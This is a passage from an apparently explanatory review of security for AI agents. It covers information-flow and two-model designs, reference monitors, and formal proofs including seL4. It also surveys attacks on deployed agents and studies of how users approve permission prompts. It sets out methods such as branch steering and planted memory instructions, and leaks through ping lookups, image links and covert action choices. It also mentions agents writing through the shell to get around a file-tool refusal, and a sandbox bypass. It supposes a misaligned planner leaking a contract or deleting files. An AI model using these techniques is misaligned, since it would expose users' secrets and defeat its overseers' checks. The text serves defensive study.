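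SPA also keeps labels on data that an agent stores for later. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday and the user says "pay it" on Tuesday. The plan is correct, but the account number may be an attacker's. The label shows that the number came from outside, so SPA blocks it from reaching the payment tool, even if the invoice is legitimate.

On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, turning on SPA's label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The checks rejected about half of the plans, usually because they passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. The checks stopped only four of 949 attacks, since fixing the plan in advance had already stopped the rest. The benchmark's attacks are mostly hidden instructions, which a fixed plan resists. It hardly tests cases like the false account number, which the label checks are meant for.

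### Controlled exceptions

An agent that never relaxes a label is of limited use, so designers allow exceptions. Declassification makes data less secret, as when Anna decides a supplier may see one figure from a confidential report. Endorsement makes data more trusted, as when she checks an invoice and confirms the account number.

FIDES can make exceptions for values that can carry little information. Suppose the agent should create a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. A quarantined model reads the email, and software restricts its answer to yes or no. An attacker can falsify the answer but can't fit an instruction into a single bit, so the policy may let the planner see the answer and create the entry. Many such answers together can carry much more information. Twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is enough to leak a six-digit code.

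The user can also make the exception. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, added this option to FIDES to make Prudentia. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the email also contains an eleventh job in white text and the user endorses the email without noticing, the hidden job becomes trusted too. Prudentia also tells the planner what the policies are, so that the planner can look for a plan that doesn't break them.

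Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether releasing private information is right depends so much on the situation. Instead, they ask the user to approve the particular action.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure usefulness. The defended agent has to finish without help, while the undefended agent may do anything, as if a person had approved every action. Real products often ask for approval before an action with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues counted only the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every such action completed 24% of tasks, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%.

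This is a good argument for companies that would otherwise make employees approve every step. Someone who currently lets an agent run unsupervised will still see the checks as a loss. The comparison also assumes that a person would refuse the harmful actions, which the experiments didn't test.

### Browsers and whole computers

Web browsing seems hard to secure because almost everything on a page may come from strangers. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated versions of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. They labelled buttons and menus as trusted and users' posts as untrusted. No attack diverted Prudentia, while 15% to 61% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the site and model. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model, because the injections no longer interfered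 with its work.

However, the tasks were unusually favourable. The agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what anyone had written. An agent asked to compare reviews for a shopper would have to read the untrusted text.

Agents that operate a whole computer are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each action, whereas the planner has to work without seeing it. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner write a program that covers every situation it can foresee. At each point, a quarantined model answers a question about the screen, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average plan had about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with 4 branches and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

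In tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design reportedly kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks without the defence. With it, the agent solved 31 of these at the first attempt and 62 within five. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defence, since the undefended agent might not solve all 109 again.

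UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 24% of all tasks without the defence. With the defence, it completed about 22% in one attempt and 29% only when allowed three. A separate, more capable model did the planning in the defended setup, which probably helped make up for the restrictions.

Token use varies with the design. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

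An attacker can't add actions to these plans but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement looks like a cookie banner. The plan includes dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

CaMeL's policies help little when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A rule about sending email can refer to the recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might close a window or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking other models for a second opinion. Attacks got past both defences, and making the second opinion stricter also blocked more harmless actions.

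### Security against usefulness

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the lost usefulness by letting a little untrusted information through. In their Twin Agent, an "explore" model reads everything but can't act, and a "safe" model acts but sees only hints of at most 100 or 200 characters from the first. They reason that a strong model can choose its next step from a small clue, while attacks on strong models tend to be long.

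Strict separation fails completely at software repair, because the safe model can't fix a bug if it can't learn anything from a stranger's bug report. An agent without hints solved none of the tasks. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent solved 62.5%, slightly more than the undefended agent, at about twice the cost.

The table shows what each defence changed. The FIDES figures for completed tasks are averages over AgentDojo's four task groups. The SPA figures compare the same agent with label checks off and on.

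| Defence | Test and model | Tasks completed, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 |
| SPA's label checks | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0% |
| Prudentia | GitLab browsing, o4-mini | 64.6% → 72.9% | 25.0% → 0% |
| Prudentia | Reddit browsing, o4-mini | 36.1% → 63.9% | 52.8% → 0% |
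| CaMeL for computer use | OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 → 31 tasks (62 in five attempts) | No overall rate; fake cookie banners succeed |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| Twin Agent | Software repair, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% (4.7% with adapted attacks) |

On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with the same model, but its low attack success rates are weaker evidence of security than CaMeL's. Apart from the computer-use tests and the last figure for Twin Agent, the experiments used fixed sets of attacks. The adaptive attacks on the twelve earlier defences showed that such sets are a poor guide to security. They are less misleading for CaMeL and FIDES, because an attacker can't change a label by rewording the attack. Twin Agent relies on the safe model and a learned detector not being fooled by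 a short hint, so its security still depends partly on model behaviour.

Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising hints against the safe model and ordering the explore model to copy them out, which it always did. The full attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again, so the successes seem to be largely random. An attacker with a 4.7% chance per attempt would still have roughly an even chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. Hu and colleagues state that the design offers no formal guarantee.

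The large losses in the table mostly come from tasks in which untrusted text has to affect what the agent does. In tasks where it doesn't, such as the browsing tests, the stricter designs cause no loss and may help. A company could therefore use a strict design for routine work and keep people involved in the rest, without waiting for a general solution.

### Where a model still decides

Some designs use a model as part of the check. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that first applies fixed rules to each proposed action, then classifiers, and finally asks a language model about cases that need more judgement. Fokou tested it by feeding 280 harmful actions directly to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the agent's own model. This is a sensible test because it doesn't rely on the agent's model behaving well. The default settings blocked 98.9% of the actions, letting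 three through, and the strictest settings blocked them all. But the set of actions was fixed, and an attacker who knew the system could look for actions that the rules don't cover and the judging model gets wrong.

In CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia, ordinary software makes the final check, but a model still writes the plan. The designs protect that model from untrusted documents, but tool descriptions usually go straight into its context, so a malicious tool can try to influence the plan. Girrens and Wang tested a version of SPA that hides these descriptions from the planner. This version completed only 14% of AgentDojo tasks even without label checks, mainly because the software often failed to match the hypothetical tools in the plan to real ones.

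FIDES and Prudentia assume that the planner itself is trustworthy, so "untrusted model" here means a model that has read untrusted text. Prudentia allows an email if either the decision to send it was made in a trusted context or every recipient may read the contents. A misaligned planner could therefore send the contract to a stranger before reading anything untrusted. Requiring both conditions would block that email, but it would also stop Anna from deliberately sending the contract to somebody new. Neither condition would stop the planner from deleting her files, because deletion discloses nothing and the decision would count as trusted.

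## What a guarantee must prove and what it must assume

A guarantee that holds whatever the model does can't depend on the model that plans the agent's actions being trustworthy, which FIDES and Prudentia assume. It has to hold even if an attacker trained the model, gave it a copy of the policy and told it to find a way around it.

### Six requirements

A designer who wants to offer such a guarantee has to establish six things:

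1. The guarantee covers every possible behaviour of the model, including behaviour that no test has produced.
2. The policy is in a formal language, so that software can decide each case by applying the rules.
3. Every route to an effect passes through the check, including indirect routes through other programs.
4. The trusted computing base is small enough for people to verify, and it withstands a model that attacks it.
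5. There is a known limit on how much information the model can hide in permitted actions.
6. The model can't change the policy, approve its own actions or fake somebody else's approval.

Several of these requirements go back to Anderson's reference monitor and Lampson's work on confinement. Covering every behaviour of the model can be the easiest to meet, because the designer doesn't have to analyse the model. If the mail server accepts messages to only one address, no output from the model can get a message to another address, so the proof only has to cover the mail server.

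Formal rules for agents are hard to write. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the policy language needs a precise meaning, and the policy normally has to refer to a well-defined set of actions. "Send attachments only to addresses in the company directory" can meet both conditions, but "Don't share anything sensitive" can't, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. The second condition is also a problem for an agent that browses the web and runs its own commands, because it has no fixed set of actions.

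Approvals need as much care as actions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) specifies what should happen between a decision to allow an action and the action itself. Permission covers one fully specified action, works once, and lapses if the action or the relevant facts change. A department can add conditions to the company's central policy but can't remove any. In each of 100 trials of a small implementation for financial transfers, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded.

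### A theorem that covers any model

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for agents that look for security holes in websites. These agents have to attack systems, but only those whose owners have agreed to be attacked. An "alignment contract" is a formal policy that defines the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden types of action, the resource limits, and who may receive which kinds of data.

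In the paper's example, a client lets the agent test any site under example.com, using only requests that fetch a page or its headers. The agent may make at most 10,000 requests, may not touch local files or start programs, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

A reference monitor runs five checks before each action. The target must be in scope, the contract must allow this type of action and must not forbid it, the budget must be sufficient, and any data the action is declared to release must go to an authorised recipient. To check the budget, the monitor adds what the new action would use to the total so far. If the limit is 10,000 requests, it allows the 10,000th and refuses the next.

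Let P be any finite sequence of actions that a model might propose, let C be the contract, and let Run_C(P) be the sequence of actions in P that the monitor allows. The theorem is that Run_C(P) satisfies C for every P.

The proof is by induction. At the start the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. Suppose that the agent's sequence of actions so far satisfies the contract, and the model proposes another action. If the monitor refuses, the sequence doesn't change. If the monitor allows it, the action has passed all five checks, so the longer sequence satisfies the contract too. David and colleagues checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

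P can be any sequence, so the proof needs no assumption about what produced it. For example, a page on the tested site might contain a hidden instruction to send every discovered flaw to evil.com. The model may follow it, but the monitor blocks the request because evil.com isn't a permitted target. The monitor would also block the request if the model had produced it without the hidden instruction.

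Two contracts can also be combined into one that allows only the targets and actions both allow and sets the smaller of their two budgets. Any sequence that satisfies the combined contract satisfies both originals. A company can therefore write its general limits once and add a tighter contract for each task, as long as both contracts measure budget use and data flows in the same way.

### Where the difficulty went

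The proof is short because most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions. The monitor has to work correctly, every action has to reach it before taking effect, and its description of each action has to be accurate. David and colleagues leave these obligations to whoever deploys the system.

Even accuracy is hard to achieve. A contract that allows only page-fetching requests needs a monitor that can identify each request's type. A check inside the operating system can detect where a request is going, but encryption hides its type. The monitor must therefore sit where requests aren't yet encrypted, and the agent must have no way to connect that bypasses it. Agents at OpenAI found such a bypass in 2026, through a shared package service.

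David and colleagues show that no method can determine, for every new tool, whether it is harmless and can therefore run unsupervised. A tool could run some other program and take a forbidden action only if that program stops. Determining whether the tool is harmless would then require determining whether an arbitrary program stops, which is impossible in general. The monitor avoids this problem by judging each action as it arrives. But a tool that can reach the hardware or the network directly bypasses the monitor, and the monitor's guarantee then no longer applies.

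The theorem also doesn't cover anything missing from the monitor's description of an action. In the website example, the description includes the request's destination, type and size, but not its content or the part of the web address after the site's name. A model could write a stolen password in that part of the address, and whoever runs the site could read it. The timing of permitted requests can also carry a message.

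Finally, the theorem promises nothing about usefulness. An agent that never finds a flaw in the client's website satisfies the contract perfectly.

### How much can permitted actions hide?

A designer who can't rule out hidden messages can still limit their size. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 outward actions a day, and ordinary software controls their timing, order, destination and wording so that the model can only choose between two versions of each. Each action can then hide at most one bit, so the agent can leak at most 10,000 bits a day this way.

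| Secret | Size | Time needed to leak it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 256 actions, or about 37 minutes |
| Contract of 50,000 characters | 400,000 bits | 40 days |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² bits | About 2.2 million years |

The limit doesn't depend on the model's intentions or ingenuity, because a sequence of 10,000 choices between two options can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages under any encoding. Compression could shorten the time needed to leak the contract or the weights, but not a random key. If the secret is a single fact, such as whether the contract is worth more than £1 million, one action is enough to reveal it.

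Limiting each action to one bit would take effort. If the model may also skip an action, it has three options instead of two, which carry about 1.6 bits. If each action has 1,024 possible versions, the model can hide ten bits in each, and the time needed to leak the weights falls to about 220,000 years. If every action can carry an unchecked one-megabyte attachment, the whole terabyte leaks in 100 days. Using more agents also speeds up the leak. A thousand of them, each limited to one bit per action, would together need about 2,200 years.

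Limiting how much data can get out can protect a model's weights but not a password, which is small enough to fit within the limit. The safest place for a small secret is somewhere the model can't read it, which is why Anthropic keeps some passwords outside the sandbox.

### An audit of existing agents

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far today's coding agents are from meeting such requirements. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in the agents. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way. They found none for 65, most of which were protections, such as limits on memory use or a log that the program can't alter. Most of the verdicts rest on documentation and analysis, but experiments on 25 of the mechanisms overturned only two.

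Li and colleagues also graded various defences by Anderson's three criteria. The table gives a selection.

| Defence | Always applied | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Software that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information flow control or two-model designs | Yes | Yes | Partly |
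| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules in the prompt do badly because they reach the model in the same text as the material they are supposed to control. The top grades for sandboxes seem too high after the escapes of 2026. "Verifiable" here means that people can check the policy in advance, but the sandbox's own code may still have bugs.

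The experiments, on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, showed that an agent can get around a check even when the check is outside the model. When the file tool refused to write to a file, the agent could write to it through the shell, a program that runs typed commands, because the check covered only the file tool. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user. An agent that can edit its saved sessions could therefore give itself instructions in Anna's name.

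An agent can be wrong even about the date. Li and colleagues found that a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, but when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. If Anna's company wants to hold back a contract until 1 March, the checker should get the date from its own clock, not from the agent.

### Guarantees with a probability

Some policies depend on facts that exact software can't establish, such as whether a document is confidential. A learned classifier can estimate this, but it makes mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy, given the error rates of the tools involved.

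In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and file B has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the redacted version of A is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the merged file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.

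However, the tool may fail on exactly the files that contain sensitive data, in which case the redacted version of A is sensitive 10% of the time. If it is never sensitive at the same time as B, the total risk is 30%. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would therefore let the file through if it assumed independence, but block it if it used the worst case. Running the tool twice may not help, because it may miss the same customer's name both times.

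The exact worst-case risk takes too long to calculate for complicated tasks, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates it. In one test, their method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the 20% limit, while a method that assumed independence blocked 60% of them. The probabilities were randomly generated, so the test shows that the approximation works, but not how many real leaks the method would prevent.

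The guarantee also requires that an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this may hold if the tools read only trusted data or are robust to such attacks. The adaptive attacks on published filters make that robustness hard to rely on. The method therefore seems better suited to handling accidental errors than attacks.

The limit also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of containing something sensitive. If the files are independent, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as 100%, so a monitor that uses the worst case would have to block the result or ask somebody.

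### A kernel with a proof

Every check described so far runs on an operating system, so a flaw in its kernel, the central part that controls memory and hardware, could defeat them all. seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it has about 8,700 lines of C code, plus some assembly code, and that verifying it took about 22 person-years. That is roughly 400 lines of C per person per year.

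The main proof shows that the C code does what a formal specification describes and nothing else. On some processors, a further proof extends this to the machine code that runs. Other proofs show that, under the specification, a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets without authorisation. These proofs don't yet exist for every processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, didn't complete the proof about secrets for 64-bit ARM processors until August.

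The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. This is some of the best evidence that a software barrier can stop attackers rather than only delay them.

The proof still depends on things outside it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

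- The hardware works as the formal model describes.
- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar number on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.

The proof about secrets doesn't cover timing, so a hostile model could still try Lampson's trick of signalling through the load on the machine. seL4 can make this harder by giving each group of programs its own time slots.

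For Anna's assistant, seL4 could keep the model out of the checker's memory and force all mail through the checker. It couldn't stop the checker from approving the wrong address, because the checker is a separate program and needs its own proof. Many agents also need a complete operating system such as Linux. seL4 can run one inside a virtual machine, but its support for virtual machines on Intel processors is unverified, as is its standard version for multiple processor cores.

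### Have cheaper proofs reached kernels?

AI made proofs of this kind much easier to produce in 2026. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected this, because a wrong proof does no harm if a small, reliable proof checker rejects it. As with external enforcement, people need to trust the checker but not the model that wrote the proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. They cover 239 points where data can enter the libraries.

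*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives the total length as about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs.

Other projects verified software to the same depth. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole execution of a program on Linux, which AI models produced with expert guidance.

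None of these projects proves an entire kernel or sandbox correct. The closest is probably a part of Anthropic's work that OpenNET describes, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the published standard, but that code is one component of a very large kernel.

Researchers have also tried AI on seL4 itself. *PROMISE* (2026) tested an automated prover on 223 theorems from the existing seL4 proofs, which measures whether AI can repeat work people have already done. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) still reported that language models struggled with such proofs, and it used ordinary software to repair the steps they proposed. The projects of October and November suggest that language models now struggle less.

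A kernel or sandbox needs a stronger kind of proof than one showing that a library doesn't crash. This is probably now a bigger obstacle than size, since a program of 18,000 instructions is already substantial. A mail checker, for example, can run for years without crashing and still approve a stranger's address. To prove that a sandbox keeps its secrets, somebody has to define a leak, describe the hardware accurately and account for programs that run at the same time. AI can help with all of this, and a verified sandbox for agents now looks realistic.

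### Guarantees about the outside world

An alignment contract limits the actions an agent takes through software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI's effects on the world. Each guarantee would rely on a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

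With a contract, Anna's company can limit who receives a document. Under the broader proposal, it might ask for a proof that nothing the assistant sends will cost the company more than £10,000. That proof would require a model of how Tom, his employer and perhaps a court would react.

Critics doubt that anybody can build such models. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, so its value depends on how well the symbols describe reality. For instance, nobody has a model of the human body that would let us prove a new molecule harmless. A computer is far simpler than a body, yet even seL4's developers concede that a cosmic ray could change a bit in memory and invalidate the kernel's guarantees.

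Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. A cautious model can treat every outcome as possible unless someone can exclude it. This seems right, but a sufficiently cautious model of biology would rule out most new medicines.

The proposal is most convincing when the world being modelled is one that people built. seL4 fits it fairly well, because the formal description of the processor is a small world model, the security properties are the specification, and a proof checker is the verifier. The proposal becomes less convincing as the effects that matter get further from the computer, so for now it is a poor answer to agents that do harm through advice or persuasion.

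### Whether the policy says what people meant

When proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this decision has already replaced proof-writing as the bottleneck. The seL4 team faced the same problem long before AI wrote proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes the behaviour they wanted.

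Ordinary instructions leave many questions open. In the website example, the client allowed tests of everything under example.com. But a name under example.com may lead to another company's server or to a private machine inside the client's network. It is unclear from the client's letter whether the agent may test those, so whoever writes the contract has to decide, and the theorem will hold even if they decide wrongly.

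An agent needs a new policy for each task, and writing every one by hand is impractical, so a language model usually translates the user's request into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that existing systems mostly don't check the translation. Ideally, the policy would allow exactly the actions that the request allows in every situation the agent could reach, but nobody can test this directly because the request is ambiguous.

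The paper divides the problem into three parts, all of which are open research problems. First, somebody has to define the terms that a request leaves undefined, such as which websites count as trusted. Second, the comparison between request and policy has to become reliable, perhaps by restricting how people phrase requests or which rules a policy may contain. Third, there should be a limit on how far the translator's policy can depart from the request, even as the task changes.

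Until somebody solves them, a model that translates requests is part of the trusted computing base. It is still safer than a model that judges every action. It can do its work before the agent reads anything untrusted, so outsiders have less chance to influence it. It produces explicit rules that Anna or an administrator can read and test on examples. A company can also put fixed limits around the translated policy, so that a bad translation can't permit anything the company has ruled out.

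These measures catch policies that are too broad more easily than policies that don't capture what the user wants. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send Tom the contract, and the policy allows one email to Tom's address in the directory, with any document he is entitled to read. If the assistant attaches last year's contract instead of the new one, Tom gets the wrong document even though the monitor checked the action, the kernel protected the monitor, and every proof still holds.

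## Attacks on deployed agents and the guidance drawn from them

Attacks on real products show which boundaries developers build around agents and the gaps in them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven such attacks published in 2024 and 2025 and identifies the established security principles that each product violated.

### Eleven attacks

The review uses five principles. Three of them (least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance) come from 1970s work on shared computers. The fourth, secure information flow, means sensitive data can't reach places the policy doesn't allow, even indirectly. Under the fifth, the "human weak link", designers have to account for people who misread a permission prompt, set too broad a policy or write a bug into the checker.

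All eleven attacks broke secure information flow. The table lists the other principles that each one broke.

| Product | What the attack did | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (first attack) | Put the agent's whole file system on the internet | Least privilege |
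| Devin (second attack) | Sent stored secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | Copied the user's later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Changed the agent's own settings so that it ran the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Stole a login token from the user's browser and took over the account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | Produced control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
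| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in website to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor | Leaked secrets from the developer's computer | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leaked secrets through a permitted command | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer | Got the agent to paste a hostile command into a terminal and run it | Least privilege, human weak link |

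Six attacks therefore broke least privilege, three broke complete mediation, two broke tamper resistance, and two broke the human weak link. These counts are rough, because the review's discussion of the ChatGPT case also mentions least privilege, and its discussion of Cursor adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. Secure information flow is a very broad category here. In one of the Devin cases, it covers the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source, which happens in every prompt injection. It is unsurprising, then, that all eleven attacks broke it, and the result gives a designer little help in deciding what to fix first.

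The review calls the cases "recent and representative" but doesn't explain how its authors chose them. Ten of the eleven come from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which the review also lists as an author affiliation. The sample may therefore reflect the kinds of attack he looks for. The newest case is from August 2025, so the products have probably changed a lot since.

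### Would a better model or a better boundary have helped?

ChatGPT can store facts about a user in a memory for later conversations. In 2024, Rehberger showed that a hostile document or web page could plant instructions in this memory through ChatGPT's Mac app. The instructions made the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. It did this by requesting an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's text included in the image's web address.

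A model could have stopped the attack by ignoring the planted instructions, but only if it ignored them on every hostile page it read. A single lapse exposed all later conversations, so even a low failure rate would have been dangerous.

A boundary that let the app load images only from approved addresses could have stopped the leak more reliably, because the request would never have reached the attacker's server, whatever was in the memory. But the planted instructions would have stayed in the memory and could still have distorted ChatGPT's answers. The app could have asked the user to confirm each new memory to keep them out, which works only if the user reads each one.

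In the Claude Code case, an instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secrets, such as access keys, and send them out using "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds. Ping looks up a computer's name over the internet before contacting it. The agent put the secrets in the name, so the lookup carried them to the attacker's server. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping.

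A more robust model might have ignored this instruction too. But Claude Code already had a boundary outside the model, which failed because its developers had wrongly treated ping as harmless. A network rule blocking lookups and connections to unknown addresses would have worked better because it applies to every command. Keeping the keys where the agent couldn't read them would also have prevented the leak. If the developers had merely required approval for ping, the outcome would have depended on whether the user read the approval request.

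These answers rely on hindsight. A boundary that would have stopped a known attack might have led the attacker to find another way through. The sample also contains only successful attacks, so it can show that products lacked certain boundaries but not how often those boundaries would hold. Measuring that would require counting all attempts, including failed ones, against agents that have the boundaries.

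### Approving without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even users who read every prompt would approve nearly all of them if few were harmful, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

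The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved quickly all along. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the refusal rate is so low that it would be unwise to treat this kind of approval as a security boundary.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%.

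Warning people about the risks may not help much either. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported and don't show that knowing about the problems made anyone less careful.

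Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people make better decisions about an agent's actions when they set rules in advance. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks. People who judged every action separately blocked about 60% of these seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked about 40%.

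The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most of the excessive actions therefore triggered prompts, and people approved 67% of those. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since the group with rules saw about 11 prompts per person, while the other group saw 18. Some approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but which a traveller might welcome.

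### How exceptions accumulate

People who tire of approval prompts can turn them off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but let the agent do more unchecked without the user noticing. If Anna clicks "always allow" for one harmless email, her assistant may later send the contract to a stranger without asking.

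Such exceptions are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that agent developers not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If so, a tool that learned its rules from them would keep allowing actions the user had approved without paying attention.

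Users also tend to lift restrictions that get in the way of their work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the product's sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Turning off permission checks takes no such work, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the relevant tool or for the whole agent.

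*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approving actions without reading the prompt causes harm.

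### Replacing the person with a filter

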